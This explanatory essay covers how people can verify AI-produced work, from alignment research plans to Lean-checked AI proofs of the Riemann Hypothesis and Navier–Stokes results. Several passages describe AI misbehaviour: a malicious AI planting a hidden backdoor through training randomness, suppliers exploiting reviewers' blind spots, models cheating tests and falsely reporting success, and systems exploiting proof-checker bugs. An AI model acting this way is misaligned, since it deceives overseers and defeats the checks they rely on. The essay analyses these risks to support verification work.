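*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether.

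Science usually corrects such errors through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that these corrections may come too late in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much the results imply. A note for the institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

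Researchers also have to combine studies that may share a mistake. Suppose five studies conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if all five depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Checking the steps of each study separately would not show which case applies.

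A reader can still check parts of such a plan. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends asking a language model for both an answer and a way to verify it, such as a checklist. The reader could then check whether an infection prevention plan follows the relevant protocols, or whether a legal memo's citations are accurate.

These checks can catch costly errors. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li report that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to a partial refund for a 237-page government report with apparent AI-generated errors, including in its citations. But a report with perfect citations can still recommend the wrong policy. A person who completes the checklist has verified only that the plan meets the listed conditions, and a plan that meets them may still fall far short of the goal.

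### Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

Many proposals for supervising advanced AI assume that people can judge work they could not produce. Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. Football spectators can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and managers spend less time judging employees' work than employees spend doing it.

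His most measurable example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet 77% of the time, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is a κ of about 0.39. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Leike draws the conclusion only for the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference.

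Wentworth thinks verification is hard in most of everyday life. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find flaws he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI.

Commenters under Wentworth's essay reply that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a better product was possible. They add that someone who delegates work can choose tasks that are easy to verify and send back whatever they can't follow. Good code reviewers already do this when they ask an author to explain or simplify a confusing passage. One commenter points out that this policy fails when a reviewer overlooks a mistake and feels sure the work is correct.

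Cunningham gives a simple model of how much easy checking is worth. Someone has n ideas of unknown value, and checking an idea reveals its value but subtracts c from the total gain. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c is less than ½, it is best to keep checking until an idea is worth at least σ = 1 − √(2c) or none are left. The expected gain, after subtracting c for each check, is then σ − σⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

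With c = 0.02, the gain is 0.48 for one idea and 0.79 for ten. With c = 0.32, it is 0.18 for one and 0.20 for ten. A system that produces many more plans is therefore of little use to someone if checking each one takes them a lot of effort. The model also assumes that a check always reveals the true value, which Wentworth doubts.

### Programs that halt

One popular counterexample seems to show that checking a solution can be infinitely harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints the number 5 and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

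Writing a program that halts can be easier than checking whether a program halts, because the writer can choose an easy program while the verifier has to handle any program. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. Someone who asked for a program that halts doesn't have to settle the conjecture, because they can send this program back and ask for one with a proof that it halts.

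The proof is a certificate that the program halts. Rejecting every program without a readable proof is sound but not complete, because it also rejects some programs that do halt. This matters little when many simple programs would work, but when every good solution is complicated, the buyer may have to reject them all.

Certificates also help with some of Leike's own counterexamples. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult unless the supplier also provides the key.

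Some requests, such as one for a secure program, have no such easy remedy. Someone can prove that a program has a security hole by demonstrating an attack. But the claim that no attack works is about every possible input, much like the claim that no plan reaches a goal. The buyer can still insist on a proof, but writing a precise specification of "secure" may take as much work as writing the program, and the proof covers only the attacks that the specification describes.

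### Careless and adversarial suppliers

A sound verifier's guarantee holds no matter who or what supplies the plan. A human reader's error rate is an average over the mistakes that the reader usually sees, so it may not apply to plans from every source.

Suppose a reader misses 1% of ordinary mistakes but 60% of one unusual kind. If one in 50 of a careless supplier's mistakes is of this kind, the reader misses about 2.2% of that supplier's mistakes. A supplier who knows about the weakness and wants to deceive the reader will use it every time, and will succeed 60% of the time. A second reader with the same weakness may not help.

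In 2022, Leike made an exception for work supplied by an adversary. In his example, a malicious AI system writes a program for training another model and secretly controls the random numbers it uses. This is enough to plant a hidden weakness in the new model, and a reviewer who doesn't know such attacks exist would miss it. He also suggested that rewriting a program that is too dangerous to run may be easier than finding out what it hides.

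A system can become hard to check without intending to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues explain that training on human approval discourages the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer from the name that it is being evaluated.

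The supplier may also have no valid answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A person who receives such an answer has to notice that it fails, and no correct answer exists to compare it with.

Another AI system can help a person check a plan by looking for flaws. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that judging a bug a model points out is much easier for a person than finding it. In earlier research he cites, people found 50% more flaws with a model's criticism than alone. Settling specific objections to a puzzle plan has the same advantage, and debate extends it over many rounds. The advantage disappears if the critic misses the same flaws as the plan's supplier, or if the person can't tell whether an objection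 is right.

Recent statements pay more attention to the kind of task. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and he suggests using it to help automate the rest. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment overall in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), but reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He also warned that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand model outputs.

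Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026 that AI agents had developed methods for reducing deception in a model. The best one outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A benchmark measured the improvement, so nobody had to predict from a written plan whether the method would work. People still had to judge how well the benchmark represents deception outside the tests.

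### Which versions of the claim hold

The table separates the versions that people often run together.

| Version of the claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person who follows the rules correctly can confirm a short valid plan, whoever supplied it | Follows from the theory | The person only has to carry out each step and test the goal |
| A particular system will miss a plan that exists | Needs evidence about the system | Complexity theory concerns whole families of tasks |
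| People check long plans reliably | Needs evidence about people | Small error rates add up, and readers share blind spots |
| A plan that is valid in a model will work in practice | Needs evidence about the model | A verifier compares the plan only with the model |
| A person can confirm that a plan meets a goal nobody can specify | Fails | The person can test only the conditions that someone has stated |
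| Checking is always easier than producing | Fails | The producer can choose an easy case, and some true claims may have no short certificate |
| Accuracy on honest mistakes carries over to deception | Fails | A deceptive supplier can choose the faults that readers miss |

The first version holds even if P equals NP. In that case, some polynomial-time program could find a short plan whenever one exists, but a particular system could still fail because it doesn't use such a program.

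## What is being trusted when a proof is too long to read?

A person can check a 40-step plan by carrying out every step, but the new proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is too long for anyone to check that way. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17.4 million lines of computer code, and reading one line per second without a break would take 201 days.

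Mathematicians have faced this difficulty before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. In January 2003 Hales announced a project to have a computer check every step, and he finished it in August 2014.

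### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in the early 2010s. Lean treats each mathematical statement as a type, in the sense in which programmers call "whole number" or "text" a type. A proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

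```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The theorem is that if we have a proof h of "p and q", then "q and p" also holds. Everything before the sign := is the statement, and the second line is the proof, which Lean users call a proof term. The program that decides whether to accept it is the kernel, and it works out what each part of the term proves:

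| Part of the proof | What it proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| h | p and q | The theorem assumes it |
| h.right | q | It is the right half of "p and q" |
| h.left | p | It is the left half of "p and q" |
| And.intro h.right h.left | q and p | And.intro joins two proofs in the order given |

The last result matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If we had written "And.intro h.left h.right", the result would have been a proof of "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it even though the theorem is true.

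A longer proof can use this theorem by name. The kernel looks up the statement, which it has already checked, and confirms that the new use fits. It never needs an overview of the whole argument, so a proof of 17 million lines becomes a long series of small checks. The time this takes depends on more than the length of the proof, because even a short proof may include a step that requires a very long calculation.

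People rarely write large proof terms by hand. They usually write instructions called tactics, some of which make Lean search for the missing steps. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that both styles produce a single term, which the kernel checks. A large program called the elaborator translates what people write into that term. If a mistake in the elaborator or a tactic produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it. The kernel should also reject a bad proof written by an AI model, so we don't have to trust the elaborator, the tactics or the model.

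### What the kernel leaves open

Four things remain to be trusted:

- The kernel has no bug that lets a false proof through.
- The axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, are true.
- The definitions in the statement mean what mathematicians mean by the same words.
- The formal statement matches the claim that people think someone has proved.

The axioms are the easiest to inspect. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the three that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, relies on. One makes statements equal if each implies the other. Another picks an object from any nonempty collection. The third lets related objects count as the same, as 1/2 and 2/4 do.

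If an author added the Riemann Hypothesis as a fourth axiom, a one-line proof of it would pass the kernel. A simple command exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem uses. It also reveals "sorry", a keyword authors use to mark gaps they mean to fill later. noze also warns about shortcuts that hand a calculation to Lean's compiler, because we must then trust the compiler too.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these concerns into a set of tests on 12 November 2026. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one that an AI system wrote:

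1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version replaces the positive whole numbers with ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

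A mistake of this kind does little harm, because the proof fails and somebody notices. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If we accidentally restricted the variable *a* to numbers that are both odd and even, the theorem would hold trivially, and the kernel would accept a two-line proof of it.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot the zero in a two-line statement, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The Xena Project gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry whose formal statement currently relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it, in which the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked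 the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof shouldn't exist. But this argument doesn't rule out every mistake. If the definition of one family on the list were so broad that it covered every group, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

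Buzzard also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. He counts 722 of them, while Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives 719. Buzzard says in one place that around 45% have Lean code, but elsewhere he counts 290, which would be 40%. In about 38 of those, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Without those 38, about 250 of the 722 papers, or 35%, have code that at least states the main theorem.

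### Compiling code from an untrusted author

Compiling a large proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could delete data or interfere with the kernel. It could also change the statement it was supposed to prove.

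Lean's *Comparator* is a program for checking untrusted proofs. A person writes the statement to be proved in a short "challenge" file, and the proof goes into a separate "solution" file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run code. It then checks that the exported proof establishes the statement in the challenge file, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. According to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one benefit is that people can inspect a short file containing only the statement.

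A proof checker's on-screen message is not enough to show that a proof is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a nonsensical short proof that Lean marked with blue ticks as correct. The proof exploited a flaw in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings of text, not a flaw in the kernel. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 was affected. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the flaw while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

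### The kernel bugs of July 2026

The kernel is small so that people can examine it closely, but it has still had bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never hold and from which any other statement follows. The attack worked only if a malicious program ran alongside the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator. The fix came out on 22 July.

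Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. Nobody knows whether this is true. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length De Moura's account of the bug, which appeared on 1 August. In Lean, the definition of a new data type can have a parameter that nothing else in the definition uses. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped these unused parameters before checking them, so someone could hide a meaningless expression in one and derive anything from it. Lean's elaborator would have detected the problem, but a program can bypass the elaborator and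 send a definition straight to the kernel.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. According to Lean (2026), this bug could also cause Comparator to accept an invalid proof, because the faulty definition was still present after the export.

The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof with another kernel, written separately. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The most widely used independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did not have the official kernel's bug, but a version one week out of date accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. The proof used the kind of expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put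 it in the place that the official kernel never inspected.

This case both supports and limits the argument for independent kernels. A proof that is wrong by accident would be very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs. But a system searching for anything that passes can find such a combination, just as searching thousands of answers turns up ones that exploit a flawed judge. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before, which Kumar thinks was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

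Using separate programs to check a proof also helps only if they were designed independently. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

### 17 million lines

The Riemann proof soon went through all of these tests. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. The table combines results from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

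| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) | No errors |
| Look for extra axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the five main theorems with the intended statements | Two separate tools confirmed the match |
| nanoda | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, another independent checker | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on calculation |

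On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They had checked it with Lean's official kernel and several others. Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

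The proof is enormous, but the statement it proves is short. Alpöge did not write the statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*) had added to Mathlib more than a year earlier. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

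The exception for 1 is harmless, but a reader has to know how Lean treats functions to see why. Although the zeta function has no value at 1, functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it a value there and the statement excludes that point. The reader also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, though others had already used that definition to prove known theorems. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

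A proof that exploits a hidden bug, as Kumar's did, might get past nanoda and the official kernel, but it should fail on con-leche and another checker, con-ron. According to Mint, both come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof follows Lean's rules. If those rules are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove their consistency within Lean itself, so it remains an assumption.

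In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly use Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove a false statement. He saw no sign of this in Alpöge's proof and bet that the proof would stand. According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the probability of anything strange is "approximately zero".

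### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

A formal proof can be sound while the paper published with it remains unchecked, as with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved that a smooth flow can break down, and published a 166-page paper with Lean code. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran the several hundred thousand lines of code through checkers they had built themselves, and that the code passed.

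People still disagreed about whether OpenAI had answered the intended question. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough for the prize. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's result covers the two versions in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The result leaves open whether a flow can break down without such a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. A kernel can't settle a disagreement about which theorem people wanted.

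*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a study led from Cambridge, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments. In one lemma, the paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version uses m + 5, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different method.

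Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of this. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, and a user who looked only at that result might have concluded that the original proof was right.

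They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, but they argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because ordinary language is ambiguous. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't stop a person from comparing one paper with one set of code.

In a post of 25 November, Aaronson dismissed people who use small differences between a paper and its Lean code to deny that AI systems are solving these problems. He is right about the theorem. But the Lean code proves only a weaker version of the lemma, with m + 5 derivatives. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 version in new work would have to check the paper's argument themselves.

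### Proofs that only people can check

The First Proof challenge shows what can happen when proofs are not formally checked. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, whose answers they had not yet made public. AI models offered proofs for all ten, but experts at first accepted only two.

The count rose as more systems took part. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report on Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that made two attempts at each problem. Most of the experts consulted judged six of its solutions correct, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's ten attempts were probably right, but it withdrew one after other mathematicians had examined them.

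The final numbers in such a challenge depend on who reads the proofs and how carefully. All ten proofs from a model may look equally convincing to someone outside the field. A Lean proof with the same errors would not have compiled, although in February few models could have written the proofs in Lean.

OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. On 20 November Aaronson noted that several AI results had needed to be retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate.

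This record is weaker evidence for Lean than it sounds. Three of the 432 papers without code were retracted, a rate of 0.7%. If Lean made no difference, we would expect two retractions among the 290 papers with code, and there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none. Few people have read most of these papers, so more errors may emerge. Knowing how the kernel checks the Lean proofs is a better reason to trust them.

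### Correct but not understood

Aaronson now assumes that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean certificates. When a paper has no certificate, he is relying on the companies' record, which includes the three retractions. That may still be reasonable, but a verifier makes it unnecessary to trust the companies.

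Some mathematicians object that accepting a proof nobody understands resembles an appeal to authority. Most people can't run nanoda on 175,187 files, so they have to take Sutherland's word for the result. The comparison is only partly fair, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat his checks, as Rubinstein did, and an ordinary authority can't be tested this way. But repeating the checks shows only that the hypothesis is true, which most mathematicians already believed.

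Mathematicians wanted a proof partly for the ideas in it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" but might help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that real insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Knowing only that the theorem is true doesn't provide that insight.

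Buckmaster has had the same trouble with a proof of his own. He and Alpöge had worked with AI models on a related problem about fluids. Tom's Hardware reports that he called the resulting proof "AI slop" and the most horrendous he had seen. Lean verified the proof on 22 August, before he had rewritten it so that people could follow it.

Alpöge admits that he does not understand every argument in the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" by news of the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI system had produced it. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years.

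The number of lines doesn't show how hard this will be, because formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. Mehta reports that Axiom turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. At that rate, the Riemann proof would fill about 8,300 ordinary pages. This estimate is rough, because code that an AI system wrote to pass a check may contain long detours that a person would avoid.

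Techno-Science reports that researchers are already trying to turn Alpöge's code into shorter explanations. They have some time before any prize can be awarded, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. As of early December, the institute had not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on Claude could win. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".
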